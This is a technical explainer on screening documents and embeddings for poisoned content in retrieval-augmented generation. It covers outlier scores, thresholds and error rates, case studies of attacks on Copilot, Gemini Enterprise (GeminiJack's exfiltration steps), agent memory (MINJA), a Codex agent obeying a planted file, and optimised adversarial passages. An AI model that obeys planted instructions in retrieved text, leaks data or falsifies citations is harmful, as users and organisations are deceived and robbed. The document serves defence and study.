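# Screening documents and embeddings for poisoned content before they enter a retrieval index

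## How a retrieval index works and what screening can measure

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of documents for passages related to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can then use material that was not in its training data, such as last week's news or a company's manuals, and does not need retraining when that material changes. However, anyone who can write to the store can influence the answers. A poisoned document is one that an attacker puts in the store so that the system will retrieve it and the model will repeat its false claims or follow its instructions.

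Screening means testing a document, or the vector that represents it, before the system can retrieve it, and then admitting, rejecting or quarantining it. Many deployments have no such step. In *RAG security*, Schneider (2026), a security consultant, describes teams that filter user input but not retrieved content, although both end up in the same prompt.

### From upload to answer

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) divides a typical system into a knowledge store, a retriever and a generator. Suppose an employee uploads a PDF of travel rules to the store behind a company's assistant. A program extracts the text. This step discards most of the layout, colour and font size information, so white text on a white page is extracted like any other text.

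A second program splits the text into passages, because a whole document is usually too long and covers too many topics to serve as one search result. Systems differ in how they split it. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) split a test collection of commercial contracts into pieces of exactly 150 words, which gave 33,530 passages. The system then embeds, stores and ranks passages rather than whole documents. A hostile paragraph in a long and otherwise honest document may become its own passage or share one with harmless text.

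The encoder, a neural network, then turns each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the passage's meaning. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) compares five encoders, which produce vectors of 384 to 1,024 numbers. Encoders normally ignore any text beyond a maximum input length, which Pathak and Sharma set to 256 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). If a store keeps passages longer than the limit, the model will later receive some text that had no effect on the vector, and no test on vectors can cover that text.

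A vector store then stores the embedding with the passage text. Comparing a query with every entry is slow in a large store, so production systems build an index that follows links between neighbouring vectors to find roughly the nearest ones. In Pathak and Sharma's tests, an index of this kind returned about 93 to 96% of the true ten nearest neighbours. Encoding a document took them 26.4 milliseconds on a laptop, and adding it to the index took another 2.0 milliseconds.

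Months later, someone asks the assistant how much a hotel may cost. An encoder turns the question into a vector, and the store returns the k passages that score highest against it. Software pastes these passages into the model's context, the text on which the model bases its answer. The rest of the store has no effect on the answer to this question. The number k is small, and *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) gives three to five as common in practice.

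Two measures of similarity are in common use, the dot product and the cosine:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here d is the number of dimensions and ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. The cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The dot product also depends on their lengths, so the two measures can rank passages differently. For a query at (1, 0), a passage at (1, 0) has a higher cosine than one at (3, 4), 1.0 to 0.6, but the passage at (3, 4) has the higher dot product, 3 to 1. Many systems avoid this by scaling every vector to length 1, which makes the two measures equal.

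Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, write top-k retrieval, for a query q, a store D and an encoder E, as

D_k(q) = Top-k over d in D of sim(E(q), E(d))

which is the set of k documents with the highest similarity to the query. A new passage therefore enters the results for q exactly when it beats the passage now in k-th place. That bar depends on the rest of the store. It is high for a question that dozens of good passages already cover, and it can be quite low for an obscure one.

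### The two conditions for a successful attack

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions that a poisoned document has to meet. Under the retrieval condition, the document must be among the k passages that the store returns for the target question. Under the generation condition, it must lead the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the context. A document can meet one condition and fail the other. A passage that only repeated the question would rank near the top but do no harm, while a persuasive lie on a subject that nobody asks about would never be retrieved.

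Thornton gives some idea of how much the second condition can vary between models. Five language models received contexts that already contained poisoned documents, across 15 attack scenarios. The attack worked in 7 of 15 scenarios on GPT-5.3 and in 14 of 15 on Llama 4. Because the retrieval step was already settled, the vectors in the store did not contribute to that difference. The exact ratio deserves little weight, since the samples are small and GPT-5.3 ran at a different sampling temperature from the other models.

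Embedding screens address only the retrieval condition. They examine a passage's vector, which determines which questions will retrieve the passage but contains very little information about whether the passage is true or whether a model would rely on it. A passage that sets the hotel limit at £120 and one that sets it at £210 should have almost the same vector.

Screening measures even a passage's chance of being retrieved only indirectly. A passage must be close to a question to be retrieved for it, but most of the scores below measure how far the passage is from other documents. They work to the extent that writing a passage to match a question also makes it unlike ordinary passages, which it sometimes does.

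*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) notes that poisoning a retrieval store changes the documents a system looks up but not the parameters of the retriever or the generator. This differs from poisoning training data, which changes what a model learns.

### Outlier scores

An outlier score is a number for how far an embedding lies from what is normal in the collection. The simplest one uses the centroid c, the average of all n embeddings in the store:

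c = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n) / n

s(x) = 1 − cos(e_x, c)

A passage scores 0 if its embedding points the same way as the average and 1 if it is perpendicular. Thornton tests this score under the name semantic drift. It takes almost no computation, but it is less useful for a store with several subjects, whose average may resemble none of them. In a collection that is half case law and half recipes, every document is some way from the centre, and a poisoned one need not be further out than its neighbours. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a layered defence that combines a centroid-based score with two others, sets the centroid-based score to zero whenever the embedding is unavailable, so a document that was never measured is treated as perfectly normal.

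Distance is not even always the suspicious direction. Si and colleagues sort the store into clusters and describe a filter against documents that sit too close to a cluster's centre, on the reasoning that passages written for the same question from the same template bunch together. (Their printed equations, read literally, discard the documents on the far side instead.)

The centroid score also treats all directions alike, and embeddings do not spread evenly. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring the distance from the mean in units of the collection's own spread in each direction:

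d_M(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

where μ is the mean of a set of clean embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary along each direction and how the directions vary together. Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose the clean points form a long thin cloud, with a standard deviation of 2 along the wide axis and 0.2 along the narrow one, and no correlation between the two. A point one unit from the mean along the wide axis scores 1 / 2 = 0.5, well inside the cloud. A point one unit out along the narrow axis scores 1 / 0.2 = 5, further than practically any clean point would be. On an ordinary ruler the two points are equally far away.

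With hundreds of dimensions the covariance matrix becomes hard to estimate. If there are fewer sample documents than dimensions it has no inverse at all, and with only slightly more the inverse is unstable. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, who use the square of this distance as their score, deal with the problem by shrinkage. They mix the sample covariance S with a perfectly round one of the same average variance:

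Σ_β = (1 − β) S + β (Tr(S) / d) I

Tr(S) is the sum of the variances, I is the identity matrix and β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the mixing. Shrinkage reduces the Mahalanobis distance's sensitivity most along the narrow directions, where that sensitivity is greatest. In the thin cloud above, β = 0.1 leaves the wide-axis score at about 0.51 but cuts the narrow-axis score from 5 to about 2.05.

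A poorly fitted detector can also flag most clean documents as poisoned. Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented DRS, a published detector that looks for shifts along directions in which clean documents hardly vary. They first fitted it on only 199 clean documents in a 384-dimensional space and set its threshold using mismatched directions. That version flagged 94.5% of clean medical passages. After they corrected both faults, it flagged 3.5%.

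A third kind of score drops the idea of a centre and looks at the neighbourhood. For the k stored embeddings nearest to x, written e₍₁₎ to e₍ₖ₎, it takes the average distance:

s_k(x) = [ (1 − cos(e_x, e₍₁₎)) + … + (1 − cos(e_x, e₍ₖ₎)) ] / k

A nearest-neighbour score works well in a store that covers many subjects, since a recipe only has to be near other recipes. It works poorly when several similar poisoned documents arrive together. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 sets of retrieved documents that each included several poisoned ones, and in 896 of them the poisoned documents were closer to each other than to the benign ones. If five similar passages arrive together, each has four near neighbours, so its score can look normal unless the screen compares each passage only with documents that were in the store before the batch.

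Raw scores from different collections, or from different topics within one, are on different scales. The usual remedy is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the mean, but outliers inflate the very standard deviation that should expose them. The robust version replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of the distances from the median:

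z = (s − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution. Suppose five documents have scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.90. The last is clearly an outlier, but its ordinary z-score is only about 2 because it raises the mean to 0.27 and the standard deviation to 0.31. The median is 0.12 and the MAD is 0.01, which gives a robust z-score of about 53. If more than half of the scores are identical, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero, so Pathak and Sharma, who apply it to counts of test queries, set a minimum value for the denominator.

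Other screens measure the text's perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts it), the length of its vector, or the number of queries that return it. A document returned by an unusually high number of queries is called a hub.

### Error rates and thresholds

To turn a score into a screen, somebody picks a threshold and flags every document that scores above it. Recall is the share of poisoned documents that the screen flags, and some papers report its complement, the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that the screen flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

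Defenders rarely have a realistic sample of attacks, so they usually set the threshold from clean documents alone. Xian and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of the scores in their trusted set, which means flagging about one clean document in twenty. The rate on new clean documents is probably higher, because the mean and covariance were estimated from the same trusted set and so fit it better than they fit new documents. Pathak and Sharma chose a threshold that gave 1% false positives on 5,000 clean documents, then applied it unchanged to 2,000 other random documents from the collection, of which it flagged 24 (1.2%).

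The share of clean passages a detector flags can differ from the share its threshold was meant to flag. Kumar and Sahaym ran the corrected DRS with a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean passages, but it flagged 10.3% on average over four collections, even though they had set the threshold on held-out passages. Presumably the 20 questions they used for calibration in each collection retrieved somewhat different passages from the 40 they used for testing.

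Many papers summarise a detector with a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors but can be misleading about how a deployed one performs. Suppose clean documents score below 0.1, poisoned ones score around 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. If a new style of attack lowers the poisoned scores to 0.3, the AUROC stays at 1.0 because every poisoned document still outranks every clean one, but recall falls from 100% to zero because no poisoned document reaches the threshold.

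Kumar and Sahaym got nearly this result with their own detector. After they lengthened poisoned medical passages to match the clean ones, the detector's AUROC was still 0.953, but at its working threshold it missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages. With the threshold reset to allow 5% false positives, it would have missed 32.1%, so much of the failure was due to the threshold and some to the ranking. They also reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses. A recall figure from such a paper is nearly impossible to interpret, because a screen that flags everything has perfect recall.

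Even with both rates in hand, the number of false alarms depends on how rare poisoned documents are. Consider a store of a million documents, ten of them poisoned, and a screen with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 10,000 | about 10,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 989,990 | about 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

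A reviewer would open about 1,100 flagged documents for every poisoned one. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one clean document in 110,000. A high AUROC doesn't rule out this problem, because even at 0.99 the average poisoned document in this store ranks below about 10,000 clean ones.

Ten poisoned documents in a million is a plausible rate. Zou and colleagues used five poisoned passages per target question in a store of 2,681,468 clean texts. Test collections tend to have a much higher share of poison. In those of Kumar and Sahaym, it made up 1.5 to 2.3% of the documents. At 2%, about two-thirds of the documents flagged by the screen in the table would be poisoned, with the same recall and false-positive rate.

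A stricter threshold reduces alerts but also lowers recall. Thornton reports results for a score based on which kinds of query return a document. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the score produced 6.8 alerts a day on a collection of 67,941 security questions and answers and 9.7 on 96,561 Wikipedia articles. These figures correspond to scoring every document once a day. One person could review that many alerts. Recall was 16.7% on the first collection and 66.7% on the second.

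False positives are easier to manage when a screen checks only new documents. At a 1% false-positive rate, a store that takes in 1,000 documents a day would quarantine about ten clean ones daily, which is a manageable number to review. Screening the million documents already in the store would quarantine about 10,000 clean ones at once.

### Before indexing, by periodic scan, or after retrieval

An admission check screens a document before it is indexed. It can use the text, the vector and the existing collection, but nobody has yet asked the question that the attacker is targeting. Pathak and Sharma instead use sentinel queries, which the defender keeps to test how widely a new document would be retrieved. Their check added 0.90 milliseconds to an ingestion path of 29.3 milliseconds, about 3%. An admission check is poor at catching a set of documents that arrive separately and look harmless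 individually.

A periodic scan of the whole index can compare all the documents with one another, including those added before screening began, and can detect changes made since admission. Schneider recommends regular audits of the knowledge base to catch such changes, together with logs that nobody can rewrite. The drawback is the exposure window between scans. With a weekly scan, a poisoned document that arrives just after one scan can affect answers for seven days. Rescanning a large store also takes much more work than testing one document, but Pathak and Sharma keep a periodic scan in their design as a backstop for questions that their sentinels do not cover.

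A check after retrieval runs on the candidates the store returns, before the model receives them. Because the question is known by then, the check can test whether a passage fits it suspiciously well or contradicts the other candidates. According to Kumar and Sahaym, filters of this kind are the dominant published defence. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists examples that rely on clustering, perplexity, conflicts between passages and the credibility of sources. These filters delay every answer. On a desktop processor, Kumar and Sahaym measured 487 milliseconds per query for one filter that combines perplexity with similarity to the query, and more than seven seconds for another that tests the retrieved passages for contradictions.

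Surveys classify poisoning defences slightly differently. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort them into admission, retrieval and generation. Generation defences change how the model combines its passages. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) groups perplexity tests run before ingestion with the isolation of embedding outliers during index construction, and describes newer defences as moving towards checks after retrieval.

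The same formula can run at more than one of these moments, but it measures something different each time. *TriShieldRAG* runs its first stage on documents at ingestion or, where there is no persistent index, on the retrieved set, and treats the two as equivalent. That seems too hasty, because at ingestion the screen compares a passage with a whole collection, while after retrieval the comparison is with a handful of passages that all resemble the same question. A poisoned passage on that question may not stand out among them. Kumar and Sahaym class DRS as an offline detector but tested it on retrieved candidates to compare it with nine other defences. In that test it missed 70% of the poisoned medical passages. Its miss rate on newly uploaded documents could be higher or lower.

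## How hostile documents reached real assistants: Copilot, Gemini and agent memory

A screen can only test documents that pass through it, so whoever installs one has to know how hostile text gets into the store. Researchers have delivered such text to several commercial assistants. An early demonstration required an account in the victim's organisation, but later ones needed only an email address to write to or a web page that an assistant might read.

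### One shared file in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's files, mail and chats. On 3 August 2024 Zenity Labs, the research group of a security company, published *RAG Poisoning*, a demonstration of how to mislead it. In the scenario, Jane wants her colleague Kris to believe a false story about who will be Microsoft's next chief executive. She writes a Word file named "Microsoft Update", containing the question and a passage that supports her answer, and shares it with him. Kris neither accepts nor opens the file, but when he asks Copilot the question, it gives the name Jane chose.

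The file entered the index because both accounts belonged to the same tenant, the set of accounts an organisation keeps in Microsoft's directory. Sharing a file within a tenant adds it directly to the index that Copilot searches for the recipient, and Zenity Labs warn that guest accounts carry the same risk. The demonstration used only one question and one file, and no success rate was given. Jane's passage presumably had no other passages to compete with, since a test tenant is unlikely to contain an honest file about Microsoft's next chief executive.

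The file is ordinary but false prose and needs no instructions to the model. Zenity Labs report no fix from Microsoft, and it isn't obvious what a fix would change, because Copilot found a relevant file that Kris had permission to read and repeated its contents, as it is designed to do. Copilot displayed its source, and a careful reader would have seen that Jane was the author.

Zenity's researchers also attacked that display, in an exercise dated 8 August 2024. According to PromptRiskDB's *Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider*, they sent an email, which Copilot added to its retrieval database as it does with any received mail. The email matched an employee's question about bank details for a wire transfer but contained the attacker's account. It also carried instructions that made Copilot treat the text as a retrieved document and change the reference in its answer.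 A source link is therefore weak protection once a hostile passage has reached the model.

### Outside senders and GeminiJack

An attacker who uses mail or chat doesn't need an account in the tenant. Bargury (2024) pointed out in slides for the Black Hat security conference that Microsoft Teams lets people message users in other tenants. In June 2025, Aim Labs reported a flaw called EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a single email could use it to make Copilot leak data from its context without any specific action by the user.

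Noma Security, another security company, found a similar flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, and called it GeminiJack. An organisation chooses which sources the assistant may search, such as Gmail, Calendar and Docs, and from then on the assistant can draw on them for every query. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* sets out what happened next:

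1. The attacker shares a Google Doc, or sends an email or calendar invitation, with hidden instructions in it.
2. An employee runs a routine search (SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* gives "show me our budgets" as an example), and the system retrieves the attacker's document.
3. The model follows the instructions and searches the company's mail and files for sensitive terms.
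4. The model puts what it found into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser tries to load the image and so sends the data to the attacker's server.

The employee gets the budgets as well, and has no particular reason to be suspicious.

Unlike Jane's file, a GeminiJack document contains instructions that a text filter can look for. An embedding screen has less evidence to use, because a search for budgets will retrieve the document only if the passage is largely about budgets, and the passage's vector therefore mixes that subject with the instructions. Noma did not measure how far the instructions move the vector.

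Sources disagree on when Noma reported the flaw to Google. Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* give June 2025, SecurityWeek gives May, and TechNadu gives 6 May. Google confirmed receipt in August and resolved the flaw by November, and Noma published its report on 8 December. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate.

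According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google's fix separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related search product with the same flaw, so the two no longer share retrieval or model workflows. That can hardly be the whole fix, since an assistant on its own can still follow instructions in the text it retrieves. Sasi Levi, Noma's security research lead, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know whether Google had started cleaning the content, changed how it parses it, or rebuilt the pipeline.

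### Why hidden text survives extraction

Hidden text on a web page survives extraction for the same reason as white text in a PDF. A browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements and then applies style rules, which can shrink an element to nothing or switch off its display. A simple text extractor collects the words from the tree but ignores the style rules, so it collects the hidden words too.

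*Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's 2026 post for the security company Forcepoint, describes a scenario in which one such page plants a false claim in an agent's memory. This memory is a retrieval store where the agent saves facts or records of past tasks, and software later retrieves the entries that seem relevant to a new request. In the scenario, an assistant reads a travel advisory about heavy rain. A hidden block on the page names a made-up firm as the official emergency booking provider and includes an instruction to remember it. The extractor converts the page to plain text in which this claim simply follows the weather notice, and the agent saves it as a fact. A month later, a user whose flight has been cancelled asks for help, and the agent recommends the attacker's firm.

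A defender could render each page and compare the visible words with the extracted ones. This has to happen during extraction, because the plain text and its embedding don't show which words were hidden.

Forcepoint says every finding in the wider report comes from a working proof of concept, but the code Faizan published for this one is a short Python simulation with no language model, which he describes as a concept, not a full attack. Its rule for what to save is a list of text patterns that match the attacker's own phrases, so the simulated agent was almost certain to save them. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, provides somewhat better evidence. It demonstrates hidden instructions entering the long-term memory of an agent on Amazon Bedrock, a commercial service.

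Faizan also proposes a risk score for each new memory, based on rules instead of embeddings. An unfamiliar contact or domain adds 30 points, a phrase such as "from now on" adds 30, and a contradiction with an existing memory adds 40. The contradiction rule could catch a false hotel limit that an embedding screen would miss, if the true limit is already stored. The simulation uses a cruder version. An unconfirmed memory starts with 25 points, each of four word patterns adds 25, and the check refuses any memory that reaches 50. One of the patterns includes the word "booking", so the check would also refuse an unconfirmed note that the user's hotel booking is for Tuesday. Faizan gives no false-positive rate.

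### MINJA: writing to memory by asking questions

An attacker can also get into an agent's memory without a document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes an attack called MINJA in which the attacker is an ordinary user. The main condition is that all users share one memory. Each record holds a past question and the agent's reasoning, and the agent retrieves the three to five records whose questions are most similar to the new one as worked examples.

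The attacker's questions lead the agent to state a false link in its reasoning, such as that patient A's data is now under patient B. By the end of the attack, the agent's memory holds records that combine ordinary-looking questions with reasoning that contains the false link. A user who later asks about patient A may get patient B's prescriptions.

Dong and colleagues tried nine such pairs in each of six set-ups. Injection success is the share of the attacker's questions for which the agent produced the false reasoning. Attack success is the share of later questions about the victim that the agent answered with that reasoning.

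| Agent and data | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical agent, MIMIC-III hospital records | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical agent, eICU intensive-care records | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping agent, Webshop | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping agent, Webshop | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question-answering agent, MMLU | GPT-4 | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| Question-answering agent, MMLU | GPT-4o | 100.0% | 68.9% |

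The averages are 98.2% and 76.8%. Later papers often report attack success as above 70%, which is true of the average, but only half the rows are that high.

Dong and colleagues concluded that screening the embeddings fails because malicious and benign records are thoroughly mixed. They support this with a plot, not an error rate, but such mixing is to be expected when the malicious records contain normal questions. They had more success using GPT-4o to judge incoming questions. With a prompt that described the patient-swapping trick, it caught 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III and none on the shopping agent. With a general prompt to flag anything risky, it caught 123 on MIMIC-III and 53 on the shopping agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on MIMIC-III.

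Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, call MINJA's test conditions idealised. They repeated the attack on a medical agent with one pair of patients. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six correct records, two of them about the victim, success fell to 6.67% and 0%. In a variant with more attack questions, retrieving ten records instead of three raised success to 38% and 27%.

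Correct records about the same patient evidently matter a lot. Dong and colleagues had mixed in 50 benign questions, but none concerned the victim. When they raised the number of benign questions from 25 to 100, attack success on three of the MIMIC-III pairs fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, while on eICU and Webshop it stayed above 80%.

In the 2026 paper, Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison, but their experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. They sent two to four attack questions where the original used 15, and their agent ranked memories by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another) rather than by embeddings. The protection probably came from good records about the patient in question, and a newly admitted patient has none, however large the system is.

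They also built a filter that gives each candidate memory a trust score, based partly on a language model's judgement. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with the maximum score, but 54 of those 82 were poisoned. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help* (2026) reports the same weakness, that confident-sounding injections earn high trust. It finds that capping the score based on the text's origin resists poisoning better.

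### Demonstrations and observed attempts

Nearly all of these cases come from researchers. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk*, from November 2026, David Kasabji of the firm Conscia says that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly. For GeminiJack, the summaries in OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) conflict. One reports that the flaw was discovered and fixed before it caused any harm, while another reports actual harm. The press reports name no victim, so the second summary probably describes Noma's demonstration as if it were a real attack.

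The clearest observed attempts to manipulate assistants are commercial. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 real businesses promoting themselves. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft did not establish how many attempts worked, and it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in Copilot.

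A more hostile case occurred outside retrieval. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the company Forever Security found a file on a customer's computer containing instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install a malicious package. The company's software stopped the attempt. The 13-kilobyte file, evidently planted for an agent to find, resembled ordinary engineering guidelines. In the company's tests, Codex obeyed it in more than 90% of attempts.

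Security catalogues now list these attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists RAG poisoning as AML.T0070 and agent memory poisoning as AML.T0080.000. The security foundation OWASP includes vector and embedding weaknesses as LLM08:2025 in its list for language-model applications, and memory poisoning as ASI06 in its list for agents.

### Write paths and what a screen sees on each

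None of the demonstrations above used support tickets or knowledge-base articles, but Faizan lists both as entry points for hostile content. The table describes common arrangements, and a particular company's may be stricter.

| Write path | Who can write | Review before indexing | What a screen would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared drive | Colleagues, guests, sometimes outsiders who share a file | Usually none; the recipient need not open the file | A whole document with a named owner, on any subject the company deals with |
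| Mail and calendar | Anyone who has the address | Spam and malware filters, which look for other things | Short texts, many from senders with no history |
| Support tickets | Any customer | Staff read them, though perhaps after indexing | Complaints, pasted logs and odd phrasing, so clean tickets can look like outliers |
| Wiki | Employees; on a public wiki, anyone | Sometimes an approval step; usually an edit history | A changed page, which it can compare with the previous version |
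| Web crawl | Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment | None, unless the operator limits the crawl to chosen sites | Extracted text, with visible and hidden words run together |
| Agent memory | The agent, under the influence of its users and of whatever it reads | Usually none; some systems ask the user to confirm | A short fact or record in the agent's own words |
| Direct database access | Administrators and anyone with their credentials | None | Nothing on admission, because the write bypasses the screen |

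Agent memory is hard to screen because its entries are attributed to the agent. Unless the software also stores the source of the underlying text, a line from a stranger's web page looks the same as one the user dictated. An attacker with direct access to the index can also alter the vectors of documents that have already passed a screen, and only a later scan of the index might detect the change.

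## Optimised passages and the filters for length and fluency

Jane's file in the Copilot demonstration matched one question and probably had no competing documents. In a store of millions of passages, a false document has to outscore many accurate ones, and it affects only questions about its own subject. An attacker with a copy of the encoder can run a program that searches for text whose embedding scores highly against a whole set of questions, whatever the text means. The two best-known signs of such passages, which ordinary false documents lack, are unusually long embedding vectors and garbled text. A filter can measure both before indexing.

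### Passages that matched almost any question

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) described an attack that later papers use as a baseline. Zhong, Huang and colleagues took real questions from a training set, grouped similar ones together, and had a program produce one 50-token passage for each group. They then added these passages to a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and searched it with questions that the program had never used. They counted the attack as successful on a question if at least one added passage appeared in the top 20 results.

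Contriever, an encoder trained on unlabelled text, did worst. A single passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of the questions, and fifty passages reached it for 99.4%. Encoders trained on questions paired with correct passages failed less often. With fifty passages, their failure rates ranged from 18.8% for a version of DPR to 80.9% for Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever fine-tuned on search queries from the MS MARCO collection. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the store, each of these encoders failed on at least half of the questions.

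The passages also worked in document collections they were not made for. When Zhong and colleagues added the fifty Contriever passages to a collection of financial documents, the passages appeared in the top 20 results for 94.1% of the questions. BM25, which matches keywords and uses no embeddings, never returned them.

Most of these passages had no message, so they would have displaced useful results without persuading anyone. When Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed sentence of misinformation, the attack's success rate on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

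### Why the vectors were long

The encoders in this experiment rank passages by dot product, which depends on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them. For a given question, a passage can score higher if its vector is longer or points closer to the direction of the question's vector. No single direction is close to questions about basketball, plant diseases and earthquakes at once, but a longer vector raises the score on every question whose vector is less than 90 degrees away.

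Suppose a store ranks passages by dot product, and two questions on unrelated subjects have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each question has a legitimate passage that scores 0.9 and whose vector has length 1. A poisoned passage with the vector (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.7 on both questions, so it ranks below both legitimate passages. If the program finds text with the vector (1.4, 1.4), which has the same direction and twice the length, that text scores 1.4 on both questions and ranks above them. Its cosine with each question is still about 0.71, so it would rank below the legitimate passages in a store that uses cosine.

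A store that scales every vector to length 1 would turn (1.4, 1.4) into roughly (0.71, 0.71). Every stored vector then has the same length, so a length filter cannot tell them apart. The filter could measure vectors before scaling, but there would be little reason to expect unusual lengths there, since the attacker gains nothing from length once the vectors are scaled.

Zhong and colleagues proposed to clip the vectors, which means shortening any vector longer than a limit α to that limit:

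e_clip = e × min(‖e‖, α) / ‖e‖

The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would make long vectors even longer. Clipping rejects no documents, so it isn't quite screening. It lowers accuracy on ordinary questions because Contriever learned to use the length of a vector as well as its direction. The table gives the paper's results for Contriever against fifty poisoned passages.

| Length limit α | Attack success | Top-20 accuracy without an attack |
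|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Near 0 (same ranking as cosine) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Even the loosest limit removed most of the attack, but it lowered accuracy by about four points. The program had optimised these passages for the dot product, so the zero in the last row shows only that an attack relying on vector length fails under cosine similarity, which ignores length. It doesn't show that cosine stores are safe from passages optimised for cosine.

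### Why the text was gibberish

The program changes a passage token by token and keeps the changes that raise its similarity to the questions. It does not check grammar, so the result is a jumble in which a few words relate to the subject. The passage for a group of basketball questions contains "rookie", "bulls" and "baskets" among dozens of words that have nothing to do with sport.

Perplexity measures this directly. For a passage of n tokens, a language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity is

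PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, and 2,000 if it gives every token 1/2,000. Zhong and colleagues used the average log-probability, which contains the same information. With this measure, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated ten poisoned passages from Wikipedia passages almost perfectly. Ten passages from one attack are too few to estimate an error rate, and Zhong and colleagues warned that attackers might learn to write fluently.

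Perplexity is also an average, so ordinary text can hide a short stretch of gibberish. If a passage combines 200 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and 50 garbled tokens with a perplexity of 2,000, the perplexity of the whole passage is only about 50. A defender can score short windows of text instead of whole passages, but more clean text will then look suspicious, because clean documents contain part numbers, tables and addresses.

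### GASLITE on nine encoders

Ben-Tov and Sharif built a stronger attack, GASLITE, in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024, presented at the security conference CCS in 2025). Each passage starts with a fixed message of the attacker's choice, followed by about 100 tokens of optimised text. They assume that the attacker has a copy of the encoder but cannot read the store. Having a copy is realistic for many systems, because popular encoders are public. MiniLM, one of the nine they attacked, had more than 300 million downloads.

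An attacker who can't read the store doesn't know what score a passage needs to reach the top ten. Ben-Tov and Sharif get round this by maximising the average score over a sample of n questions. Because the dot product is linear, this average equals one dot product with the average question:

(1/n) Σ E(qᵢ) · E(p) = q̄ · E(p), where q̄ = (1/n) Σ E(qᵢ)

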